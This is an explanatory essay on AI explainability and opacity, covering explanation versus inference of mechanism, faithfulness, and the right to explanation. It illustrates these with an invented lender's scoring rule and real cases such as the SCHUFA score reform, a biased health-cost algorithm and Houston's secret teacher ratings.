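# Explaining AI decisions to the people they affect, and inferring how a system works from its outputs

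## AI decisions, the people they concern, and what each can see

Banks, employers, hospitals and public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to judge, rank and advise people. A bank's system scores a loan applicant, an employer's software sorts CVs, and a chatbot tells a tenant whether her landlord may keep the deposit. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes how New York City assigns children to schools with a matching algorithm that combines priority rules with random numbers, and how officials do not disclose the process to parents or students. People affected by such systems mostly get a result and little else. Researchers who work on explanation study what these people would need to be told to understand the result, and those who work on inference study how much an outsider can work out about a system from its results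 alone.

### An invented lender

Much of the subject fits a case small enough to work out in one's head. An invented lender gives every applicant a score:

score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × missed payments + 1 × whole years at the current address

The lender approves anyone who scores 6 or more and refuses everyone else. One applicant has an income of €30,000, one missed payment and two years at her address. Her score is (2 × 3) − (3 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 5, so the lender refuses her. She does not know the rule and sees only the refusal unless the lender tells her more.

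In machine learning, a model is a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that rule. The lender's parameters are the multipliers 2, −3 and 1. The pass mark of 6 is a separate number that the lender can raise or lower depending on how much risk it wants to take.

The lender could have chosen the multipliers by judgement or set them by training. Suppose it has records of 10,000 old loans that show who repaid. A training program starts with arbitrary multipliers, predicts the outcome of each loan, measures how far the predictions miss, and shifts every multiplier slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until further shifts barely reduce the error. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes training as repeatedly adjusting a model's weights using examples ("weights"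 is the usual word for the parameters of a neural network). Once a model is in use, its parameters usually stay fixed, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), so two people who apply a month apart are scored with the same multipliers unless the lender has retrained the model in between.

A neural network is a model made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, as the lender's rule does. It then applies a simple curve or cut-off to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. One unit is easy to follow, but a large network can have billions of weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, such as missed payments.

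A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next fragment of a text. It answers a question by producing one fragment, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, and they usually have it choose each fragment partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers even when the model's parameters have not changed.

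People design the training procedure, and the procedure produces the rule. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A loan officer who chose −3 for a missed payment can explain why she chose it. If training produced the −3, the lender can still read the number, but would have to investigate separately why the old loans led to −3 and not −2.

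The model is also seldom the whole system. A company that deploys a language model often puts a standing instruction (a system prompt) before the user's input, and may have the system look up documents before it answers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* counts neither the prompt nor the retrieval step as part of the model, since neither consists of parameters. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that people outside a vendor may be unable to tell whether its "model" is one machine-learned object or an assembly of parts, some learned and some programmed by hand. For example, a lender could apply a hand-written filter before a learned score, and a rejected applicant would not know which of the two had rejected her.

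### Who sees what

An affected person is someone about whom an organisation uses a system's output, whether or not she operates the system herself. A user gives the system inputs and reads its outputs. The refused applicant is an affected person, and she is also a user if she fills in an online form and the result appears on her screen. If a loan officer types in her details instead, the officer is the user. There are three other roles, and people in each role can see different things.

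| Role | In the lender's case | What this party normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The firm that built the scorer | Code, parameters, training data, and as many outputs as it cares to produce |
| Deploying organisation | The lender | Many applications and their scores, its own pass mark, and later repayments; the parameters only if it built the scorer or its contract provides for them |
| User | The loan officer | The details she enters and the output for each |
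| Affected person | The applicant | One decision about herself |
| Auditor | A regulator or outside examiner | Whatever the law or the organisation grants, from a sample of outputs up to code and parameters |

Researchers describe these views by degree of access. With black-box access, a person can only give a system inputs and see its outputs. With white-box access, a person can inspect or alter a model's parameters and internal activity. The applicant has less than black-box access, because she cannot send the lender a hundred variations on her own details and see the results. She has one input and one output, and she may not be sure which of her details the input included.

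The deploying organisation does not always see much more than the people its decisions affect. Many companies rent a model from a host, which runs it on its own computers and returns the outputs over a network. A bank with this arrangement has plenty of outputs but no access to the parameters, so it may be unable to look inside the scorer when a customer asks how it works. Open-weight models are different because their developers publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that others can then reuse, modify or adapt the models. Anyone with the skill and hardware has white-box access to such a model, but not to the prompts, filters and pass marks that a particular organisation has added.

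Some facts about a system appear only across many decisions. Cofone and Strandburg recall that Amazon developed a CV-screening program and found, when testing it, that it systematically disadvantaged women. A woman could not have seen this pattern from her own rejection letter, but an auditor with a few thousand outputs and the sex of each candidate could find it without reading the code. Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose that regulators ask early for error rates, overall and by group, because these reveal little that a competitor or a cheat could use. Regulators can then demand more information if the rates look wrong. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that disclosure should differ by audience, because applicants, competitors and the general public want different information and would use it differently.

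### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why a person may be unable to see how an algorithm reached its result. The organisation may keep the workings secret, the person may lack the technical knowledge to read them, or the workings may be too complex for anyone to follow. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Publishing the workings ends the secrecy, but it does little to help people who cannot read them, and it does not help at all when even the developers cannot follow the model.

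Organisations defend secrecy mainly on two grounds. One is gaming, where people who know the rule make themselves look better than they are. The worry has some basis. Cofone and Strandburg cite work by Möhlmann and colleagues on Uber drivers who used online communities to form coalitions and exploit loopholes. Uber found some of the loopholes and updated the system to make gaming harder. But Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases the risk only when four conditions hold. The system's proxies (its stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know) must be loose enough to allow gaming. People must be able to change the characteristic in question. The change must benefit them enough to be worth making, and it must improve their score without making them more deserving of approval.

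Of the invented lender's three inputs, only years at the current address comes close to meeting all four conditions. Applicants cannot undo a missed payment, and a higher income, if the lender checks it, actually makes them a better risk. But an applicant who puts off a move gains a point a year and may be no more likely to repay. Even so, this is a slow way to cheat, and it seems a weak reason to hide the whole rule.

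The other ground is trade secrecy, which protects a company's investment from rivals who would copy the result for nothing. Cofone and Strandburg accept that purpose but think it is weak when the public has already paid for the development, for instance when an agency builds its own system or commissions one under a contract that covers the cost. A private lender with competitors has a better claim, but Cofone and Strandburg would not let the lender judge that claim itself.

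Whether a system is too technical to understand depends on who is looking at it. Anyone with school arithmetic can read the invented lender's rule, but if the same rule were inside a few hundred lines of code, most applicants couldn't follow it, though a programmer could. Technical detail can also be the wrong kind of explanation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel discussion, observes that a model's mathematics may help its developers but not a doctor or a patient. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where a system is opaque only to its users, as distinct from cases where the opacity extends beyond them. It treats shallow opacity as a question of power, since knowledge that only one side has gives that side an advantage.

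Complexity is the hardest of the three to remove. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they expect it to widen as models grow unless methods catch up. But developers choose some of this complexity. At the 2022 panel, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University gave three reasons why they use models too complex to be fully transparent. Such models can be more accurate, especially with images and sound. Systems in which many models interact are hard to disentangle. It is also more convenient to train an opaque model first and offer a partial view of it afterwards. The first reason would hardly apply to a lender whose model has three inputs.

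Cofone and Strandburg think that debate has overemphasised technical opacity, because an organisation can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, such as the characteristics of its training data and the main design choices. That is true, and compatible with what Barez and colleagues say, since facts about a system's data and design do not describe its internal steps. The refused applicant might well learn from such a disclosure that the lender turns away one good borrower in ten, but she would still not know what had counted against her.

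### A real score that people can add up

A recent German reform comes close to testing what happens when an organisation reduces all three kinds of opacity together. SCHUFA, a private company and Germany's largest credit reference agency, holds data on more than 68 million people. According to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*, it replaced a score based on about 250 attributes with one that uses twelve criteria on 17 March 2026. The new score runs from 100 to 999 and, like the invented lender's rule, is the sum of the points earned on each criterion.

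mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the values. A clean payment record brings up to 264 points, twenty years at the current address up to 94, a credit card at least fifteen years old up to 81, and a mortgage 55. The twelve maxima add up to exactly 999. Mondaq includes the consumer's age among the criteria, but neither mobiFlip's list nor the one in inSüdthüringen's *Verbraucher können nachrechnen* contains it. What both contain is the age of a person's oldest bank contract, oldest credit card and current address, on all of which a 22-year-old will do badly.

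People still complained. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, draws on cases that came to advice centres between March and May 2026. The centres chose striking cases, so the report does not show how common such complaints are. Some people could not find out which factors had moved their score when the system changed, and got only general replies when they asked. One man wanted to correct the recorded age of his address. SCHUFA offered to do so only if he provided an official certificate at his own expense, and did not tell him where the figure had come from.

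Other complaints question the criteria themselves. A man with more than €300,000 in available cash and no debts scored 695, which is classed as "acceptable". The published criteria explain this, since none of the twelve takes savings into account. Another person asked what his flat had to do with his finances. He evidently understood that his address counted but saw no good reason why it should. Adding up the points shows how a total was reached, but not why twenty years in one place should be worth 94 points.

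The score is also only part of the loan decision, which SCHUFA leaves to the lender. The lender may consider income and other factors that the score omits. SCHUFA stresses that the person and the company now see the same score. But Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (30 September 2026) reports that companies can obtain additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA denies being less transparent than it claims. A person could therefore reproduce her score exactly and still not know all the information the lender had.

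The hypothetical applicant knows much less. She has only her own details and a refusal, with no list of criteria and no points to add up. What would make the refusal understandable to her? And what could she work out about the scorer from this one output, or from as many as she could collect?

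## Explaining a decision and inferring how it was made

A lender gives an applicant an explanation when it tells her that it refused her the loan because she missed a payment. She makes an inference when she compares her refusal with her friends' approvals and concludes that missed payments count against applicants. People call both "explaining", and researchers often do too. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews what philosophers and psychologists have found about how people explain things to each other. It distinguishes the mental process of finding the causes, the account that results, and the social process in which one person passes the account to another.

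Here, "explanation" means an account that someone gives someone else to help them understand why an output came about. It succeeds when that person understands. An inference of mechanism is a conclusion about a system's internal steps, drawn from evidence such as outputs. It succeeds when it is true and the evidence supports it, even if nobody else hears of it. If an applicant correctly guessed all three of the lender's multipliers from one refusal, her inference would still fail because the refusal wouldn't support it.

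Explaining a decision and inferring how it was made are easy to confuse with justifying the decision, which means giving reasons why it was right, and with predicting what the system will do next.

| | Question | Succeeds when | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why did this output come about? | The person addressed understands | The applicant grasps that the missed payment took her below the pass mark |
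| Inference of mechanism | By what internal steps does the system work? | The conclusion is true and the evidence supports it | An outsider shows that the program adds up points and compares the total with 6 |
| Justification | Was the decision right? | The reasons show that it was a good decision | The lender shows that too many people who score 5 fail to repay |
| Prediction | What will the system do next? | The forecast comes true | A car dealer who sends buyers to the lender forecasts that it will refuse the next one |

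Miller stresses that a justification need not describe how anyone reached the decision. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) likewise separates why a behaviour occurred from whether it was correct. A lender can fully explain a bad decision, for instance by admitting that a clerk typed someone else's missed payment into the file. The man who asked what his flat had to do with his SCHUFA score already had an explanation and wanted a justification.

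### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. They give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. It will produce convincing text about a model's decision, but the text isn't guaranteed to match what the model did.

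People may also disbelieve a true explanation. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) notes that people may understand an explanation and still find it implausible, particularly when it contradicts what they already believe. The refused applicant, for example, may well not believe that one more year at her address would have brought her up to 6 points and got her the loan, even though it is true.

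Simulatability is how well someone can predict a system's outputs on new inputs. Jacovi and colleagues observe that it tests a person's understanding of the system only by whether they predict the final decision. Someone can predict correctly while misunderstanding how the system works, and a wrong prediction shows that they have misunderstood something but not what.

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers, and simulatability by giving people new cases and counting their correct predictions. Faithfulness is harder to measure because comparing an explanation with what produced the output requires already knowing what produced it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers therefore use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify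 Without Explaining* (2026) requires, at minimum, that a check be able to refute the explanation. It cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues on explanation methods whose output stays the same when someone replaces a model's trained weights with random ones, so these methods cannot be describing what the model learned.

Explanations also differ in what they are meant to be faithful to. A sentence about the missed payment can be entirely faithful to how the lender's decisions depend on the inputs without describing the steps between input and decision.

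### Four cases from the lender

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you." This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. It is true, since her score would have been 6 + 2 = 8. She understands it, so to that extent it works as an explanation, but she can't infer the internal steps from it. The sentence would be just as true if the lender refused everyone with a missed payment, or if a neural network had made the decision. If she wrongly infers from it that the lender turns away everyone with a missed payment, she may wait years for the missed payment to disappear from her record, although one more year at her address would be enough.

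Now suppose the lender replaces its rule with a neural network that has a million weights. An engineer has all the weights and can reproduce the refusal exactly. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, in a 2021 paper, would count a complete list of the weights and inputs as an explanation, because the output follows from it by deduction and complexity does not make something less of an explanation. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI stands for "explainable AI"), disagrees, partly because the weights make no sense in terms of the original inputs. The applicant could not do anything with a million numbers. The engineer could usefully tell her that a clean record would have changed the result. But the engineer would find that out by rerunning the network without the missed payment, which anyone with black-box access could do without seeing the weights.

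In the third case, the lender sends a letter blaming the refusal on the number of credit cards the applicant holds. Many people would find this convincing, but the lender's rule has no input for credit cards. The applicant cancels two cards, applies again, scores 5 again and is refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. This one seems worse than no explanation, because without the letter she would have kept her cards and might have kept looking for the real reason.

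The last case is the car dealer, who regularly fills in applications to the lender for his buyers and sees the results. At first, all his buyers earn €30,000 and have lived at their address for two years. He expects the lender to refuse anyone with a missed payment, and he is right every time. Then a buyer with an income of €50,000 and one missed payment scores 9 and gets a loan. The dealer had tested his predictions only on buyers with the same income and the same time at their address.

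After seeing many more applications, he finds a better method. He starts at €30,000, adds €15,000 for each missed payment and subtracts €5,000 for each year at the current address. He predicts approval if the buyer earns at least the resulting amount. This rule is the lender's own condition rearranged, so he now predicts every decision correctly. But nobody has told him how the lender decides, so he does not know that it adds up points, and he could not explain to a disappointed buyer why a missed payment should count as much as €15,000 of income.

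### What people ask, and what they hear

Miller's main finding is that everyday explanation is contrastive, selective and social. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and philosophers call the alternative the foil. The refused applicant might want to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it approved her neighbour but not her, or why it approved her last year but not this year.

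These questions can have different answers. Suppose the neighbour has the same income and also one missed payment, but has lived at his address for three years, so he scores exactly 6. "Because you missed a payment" explains why she was not approved, but not why he was, since he missed one too. He was approved and she was not because he has lived at his address a year longer.

Miller admits that it may be hard for a system to identify the foil when people leave it unstated. Mistakes are less likely when there are only two outcomes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that contrastive and counterfactual explanations are distinct when a system chooses among several outcomes, but less so when it chooses between two. If the lender also offered loans at a higher rate, it would need to explain separately why the applicant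 didn't get one of those.

Some philosophers doubt that contrast matters that much. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every why-question has a hidden foil, since people sometimes ask out of plain curiosity. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who suggested that older theories of explanation can handle contrast well enough without a special theory. Neither doubt makes much difference to a refused applicant, who has a foil because she hoped for approval.

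Miller uses "selective" to mean that people seldom expect the complete cause of an event, and pick out one or two causes from many. He uses "social" to mean that the person explaining fits the account to what they think the listener already believes. Both habits make explanations shorter and easier to follow, but they also give the lender some choice over which causes to mention. It can mention the missed payment, which nobody will dispute, and leave out the points for years at an address, which might bring complaints.

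Miller goes further. If the purpose is to win someone's trust, he writes, persuading them might sometimes matter more than telling them the true cause. A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue, because plausibility serves an aim of the person explaining. Their view fits the credit-card letter better than Miller's does. The lender wants the matter closed and the applicant wants a loan, so a letter that closes the matter can leave her worse off.

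Listeners also add things they weren't told. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people make sense of AI systems much as they make sense of one another, by imagining what the other was thinking. They describe a self-driving car that speeds because debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. A full account would give the cause (the debris), what the software took the sign to be, and what would have happened with a clean camera. If any of these is missing, people fill it in themselves, often wrongly. The paper cites research by Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer science students and people without that training attributed human-like thinking to AI systems.

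The applicant could easily make this kind of mistake. If she is told that her missed payment counted, she might assume the lender thinks she is careless, and write back that she was in hospital at the time. A loan officer might relent, but the rule has no input for hospital stays, so her score would stay at 5.

Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it gives the listener a coherent picture that the system's later behavior doesn't contradict. On this view, faithfulness is useful but not necessary. They note that people routinely accept each other's explanations without proof that they are correct, and that a listener who meets a contradiction can ask again and revise. This standard is reasonable for someone who sees many outputs, such as the car dealer, but too weak for the applicant, who sees only one decision. Until she applies again, she has no other decision that could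 contradict the letter about her credit cards. Explanations for people in her position must therefore also be faithful.

Páez would rather give up on defining "explanation" in AI and aim for understanding, which he considers an ability. People who understand a system can say what would have happened if things had been different, and they know how to get a result they want. They may also be able to repair the system, profit from it or cheat it. Knowing a cause is not enough for understanding. In an example Páez borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but knows nothing about the greenhouse effect.

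Páez thinks little of counterfactuals offered one at a time because, in his view, they tell people how to change an output but not why it changes. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who tested whether participants could identify the decisive factor in a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Participants who saw only counterfactuals did no better at either task than those who got no explanation. Those who saw rules did better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the advice. Páez prefers surrogate models, which are simple models, such as short decision trees, that imitate the complicated model closely enough to be useful.

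The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a single counterfactual teaches people how a system behaves in general. The applicant may not need to know that much, though. If she only wants to know what would get her the loan, the right information is how to change the output. The car dealer also passes Páez's test rather well, although nobody has explained anything to him.

### When someone needs the mechanism

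Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that counterfactuals, and methods that highlight influential inputs, do not show how a model's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, and so do not let anyone predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would have shown that it mattered, but not why. When researchers examined the network, they found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

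Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour down into smaller functions, finding the parts that carry these out, altering the parts and watching what happens. Chris Olah and colleagues did this with an image classifier called InceptionV1. They identified a group of units, spread over five layers and involving about 50,000 parameters, that detects curves. They then built a curve detector of the same design by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Because the researchers rebuilt what they claimed to have found, this is good evidence of a mechanism, though only for one small part of one network. Kästner and Crook accept that such work takes a lot of resources and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high, and they regard the less demanding methods as complementary.

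Páez is more pessimistic. One of his arguments is that nobody can verify a true account of why a neural network gave an output, because the hidden layers are inaccessible and many different parameter settings would perform equally well. Kästner and Crook are optimistic partly because the learned weights are fully known and open to any experiment. They are right for anyone with white-box access. Even if the training data don't single out one parameter setting, the engineer can read off the one her lender's network has. Páez's other objection, that the weights do not translate into anything like income or missed payments, is harder to answer. Kästner and Crook are in effect proposing a research programme to produce that translation.

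Its results would go mainly to engineers and auditors, and the applicant would benefit indirectly, if at all. Kästner and Crook suggest that laypeople's trust in technology often depends on the belief that someone understands it deeply.

A user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such a self-explanation is not grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer. The model runs again and produces another text. If it has no access to the weights and internal activity that produced its first answer, he argues, the second text cannot report them. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they are supposed to explain. He uses "mechanismal explanations" for accounts that do represent facts about the model's workings.

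His examples of the latter include LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted formula to a system's outputs around a single case. Kästner and Crook use LIME as an example of a method that does not show how a system works inside. Their view is more convincing, because LIME can be applied to any classifier and describes how the output varies with the input. Sarkar's argument also depends on the condition in its "if" clause. A second run could not report on the first if it had no information about it. Many experiments have now tested whether some information does get through.

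Sarkar concedes that people, too, rarely describe mechanisms when they explain themselves. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, in an article for Warwick Business School, write that people often make up reasons after the fact without knowing it, and that human relations survive this because people question and test what others tell them. They propose questioning and testing what AI systems say in the same way. They also admit that a stated reason is a much less reliable guide to the underlying process in a current AI system than in a person, and that a system could give consistent answers and still be untrustworthy.

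Sarkar himself thinks exoplanations can help users evaluate an answer. If a chatbot cites a rule of tenancy law when the tenant asks about her deposit, she can look up the rule and see whether it supports the answer. She can test the justification this way without knowing whether the rule played any part in producing the answer.

### Is the difference only one of detail?

According to the philosopher James Woodward, one thing causes another, roughly, if someone could change the second by intervening on the first alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* draws on his work to describe the content of a causal explanation as a set of claims about what would happen if someone altered the thing in question. "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you" is such a claim, so it seems to describe causal structure already, and a description of the program's internal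 steps would only describe more of it. Even Páez thinks that a theory like Woodward's suits neural networks better than theories of causation that require physical processes.

The objection is right that the counterfactual is a causal claim, but collecting more counterfactuals does not reveal the program's internal steps. A rival lender's program could use the car dealer's method, working out the income each applicant would need and comparing it with what she earns. For the refused applicant, the required income is €30,000 + €15,000 − €10,000 = €35,000, so the rival refuses her as well. The two programs make the same decision about every applicant, so any counterfactual about income, missed payments or years at an address that is true of one is true of the other. Someone who knew all of these counterfactuals still could not tell which program was running.

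Someone would have to intervene inside the programs to tell them apart. Adding one point to the applicant's total in the first program turns the refusal into an approval, but the rival program has no total to change. On Woodward's account, the claim about the total is causal in the same sense as the claim about the missed payment. However, the claim about the payment concerns changing an input, while the claim about the total concerns changing a value inside the program, which more detail about inputs cannot establish.

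A defender of the objection could answer that the way outputs depend on inputs is the mechanism, described coarsely. Talking that way does the applicant no harm, since either program would approve her after another year at her address. But an engineer who had to repair or modify one of the programs would soon notice the difference between how its outputs depend on its inputs and how it works inside.

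Explaining a decision is different from inferring how it was made, even when the content is identical. The applicant can understand the lender's statement about her missed payment and believe it without any evidence. An auditor can establish by experiment that the same statement is true without ever telling her.

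## What affected people need to understand, and whether it is owed to them

The refused applicant could reasonably ask the lender five questions. What was it trying to judge about her? What standards does it say it uses to judge people? Which features and weights actually produced her score? What information about her did it use? What can she do now?

The invented lender is trying to judge whether applicants will repay. Suppose it says on its website that it looks for "financial reliability and personal stability". Those are its stated criteria, the standards an organisation says its system uses. Its operative criteria are the features and weightings that actually determine the outputs, here the three inputs, their multipliers and the pass mark. The information about her is whatever the lender has on file for those three inputs. If her bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, the lender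 should have approved her, but she would not discover this from even a good explanation of the criteria. Depending on all of this, she might dispute the record, wait a year, or try a lender with a different rule.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, makes some of the same distinctions. Its *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, the data behind it, and whom to contact for a human review. An organisation could honestly give its stated criteria as the reasons for a decision and still be wrong about what its system does.

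### When cost stood in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm was typical of an industry-wide approach and affected millions of patients. Its stated criterion was need, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

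Cost is an imperfect stand-in for medical need because it depends both on how sick people are and on whether they get treatment. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month and the other can only get an appointment twice a year. The first costs more, so a program that predicts cost accurately will rank him higher, although the second may need the extra help more. In the United States, unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients.

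Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score had measured need, the two groups would have been about equally ill. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5. These figures describe one algorithm before 2019 and don't show how such programs perform now.

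As with Amazon's CV program, nobody could have seen the pattern in a single result. The health system could not have found it by checking the predictions against later bills, because the algorithm may have predicted the bills quite well. Someone had to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness for many patients. Even a patient who learned that the algorithm used cost could not have seen the problem without knowing what cost stood in for.

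### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

Teachers in Houston, by contrast, knew roughly what their employer was measuring but could not check whether it had measured them correctly. Between 2011 and 2015 the school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program licensed from the software company SAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the program compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A ratio of 2 or more put the teacher in the highest of five categories, and a ratio below −2 in the lowest.

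Suppose the pupils of two teachers both fall 3 points short of average growth, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6. Dividing each shortfall by its standard error gives about −2.1 and −1.9, and only the first teacher lands in the lowest category. An expert for the teachers testified that there is no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99. But in 2012 the district had made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts, and had set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

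Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. SAS kept the equations and code secret from both the teachers and the district. The district did not audit the scores, and conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, though he had far more access to the code than any teacher did. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which could change everyone else's score.

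The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, and an appeals court held that the controllers should have had the chance to run their own tests. In the same way, he wrote, the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, so their claim about unfair procedure could go to trial. He dismissed their other claims. He thought the scores might be a blunt tool but not an irrational one. He also did not find the standard too vague, since teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about how the program measured effectiveness.

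The stated criterion was therefore clear enough for the judge, and he left aside whether growth in test scores measures good teaching. But the teachers had lost the chance to find a wrong test result or a fault in the code. He wrote that if a public agency can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to overturn the policy. He did not think SAS had to publish its secrets.

The case never went to trial. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district settled, paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using the system. The teachers' union, the AFT, describes a more limited agreement, under which the district would restrict its use of such scores and set up a panel, including faculty members, to discuss how it appraises teachers.

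Decisions made by a formula can be checkable. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, divided CHF 378,901 among cultural projects. The residents first agreed on eight aims and how much each should count. An algorithm then gave virtual budgets to individual residents and to groups that represented the aims, and funded a project only when its supporters could together cover its cost. Each of the 43 funded projects came with a receipt showing how much had come from individuals and how much from groups, which the residents could inspect and reproduce. But the residents were the ones making the decisions, and an applicant that received no funding, such as a theatre company, might have found the receipts less satisfying.

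### The argument for a right to explanation

The Houston teachers could appeal to the US Constitution because they had public jobs. Most people turned down by an algorithm have no such protection, and their rights under statute vary. Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that they have a moral right to an explanation. She adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that rights are limits on what decision-makers may do. To justify such a limit, she has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

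Her first premise is that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They want to have a say in the rules that govern them, to be able to plan how to meet those rules, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. The applicant is planning when she puts off a move for a year to gain a point, and seeking a correction when she disputes the missed payment.

Vredenburgh's second premise is that this interest matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid it. She includes private organisations that distribute goods such as credit, because people have too much to lose by going without. Those who set the rules in these institutions often know little about the people affected, and may set them for bad reasons. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies make it harder for outsiders to object, and her argument covers both.

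The third premise is that people cannot advocate for themselves without knowing the rules and how they apply. To challenge a decision, they need the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need the rule and general facts about what produces the result the institution wants. If people who move often are more likely to fall behind on payments, the lender might tell applicants that this is why it counts years at an address. Unlike telling the applicant what change would have reversed her refusal, this gives her a reason she can dispute. She might reply, for example, that nurses move often because hospitals rotate them, but repay reliably.

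### Would an inspector be enough?

A regulator could examine the system instead, so that the applicant does not have to. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* favours judging automated systems by their outcomes. The case of the health-care algorithm supports this proposal, since researchers found the algorithm's bias by comparing outcomes across patients.

Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. The employers all used personality tests, and all rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh admits that the father managed this with evidence alone. But someone without a lawyer in the family would probably not have seen what "red" meant, because it is hard to tell that the use of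 a trait is objectionable without knowing why an employer considers it relevant.

The example arguably shows that Behm needed a lawyer more than an explanation. Houston is better evidence for her conclusion, because the teachers there had an expert, and even he could not check their scores without the missing information. An inspector might also have found the program accurate on average even though one teacher's file contained another teacher's pupils. That teacher is most likely to notice the error, since she knows whom she taught.

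American discrimination law already combines the two approaches, as Vredenburgh points out. Regulators look for statistical disparities between groups and, when they find one, make the employer justify the practice behind it. By their rule of thumb, no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the employer would have to justify its hiring practice.

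Another argument for explanation starts from the public rather than the individual. According to MINT Research's summary of *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar argues that the public at large must be able to know how governing power works and, if necessary, challenge it. On this view, a report to a regulator would not be enough if the regulator did not publish it.

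### What explanations cost

Vredenburgh's last premise is that organisations can provide explanations at a tolerable cost. She thinks the main difficulty is that a short, general explanation is cheap but may not help a particular person. A detailed explanation that fits the person's circumstances may help, but an organisation would have to collect a great deal of information and employ many people to write such explanations.

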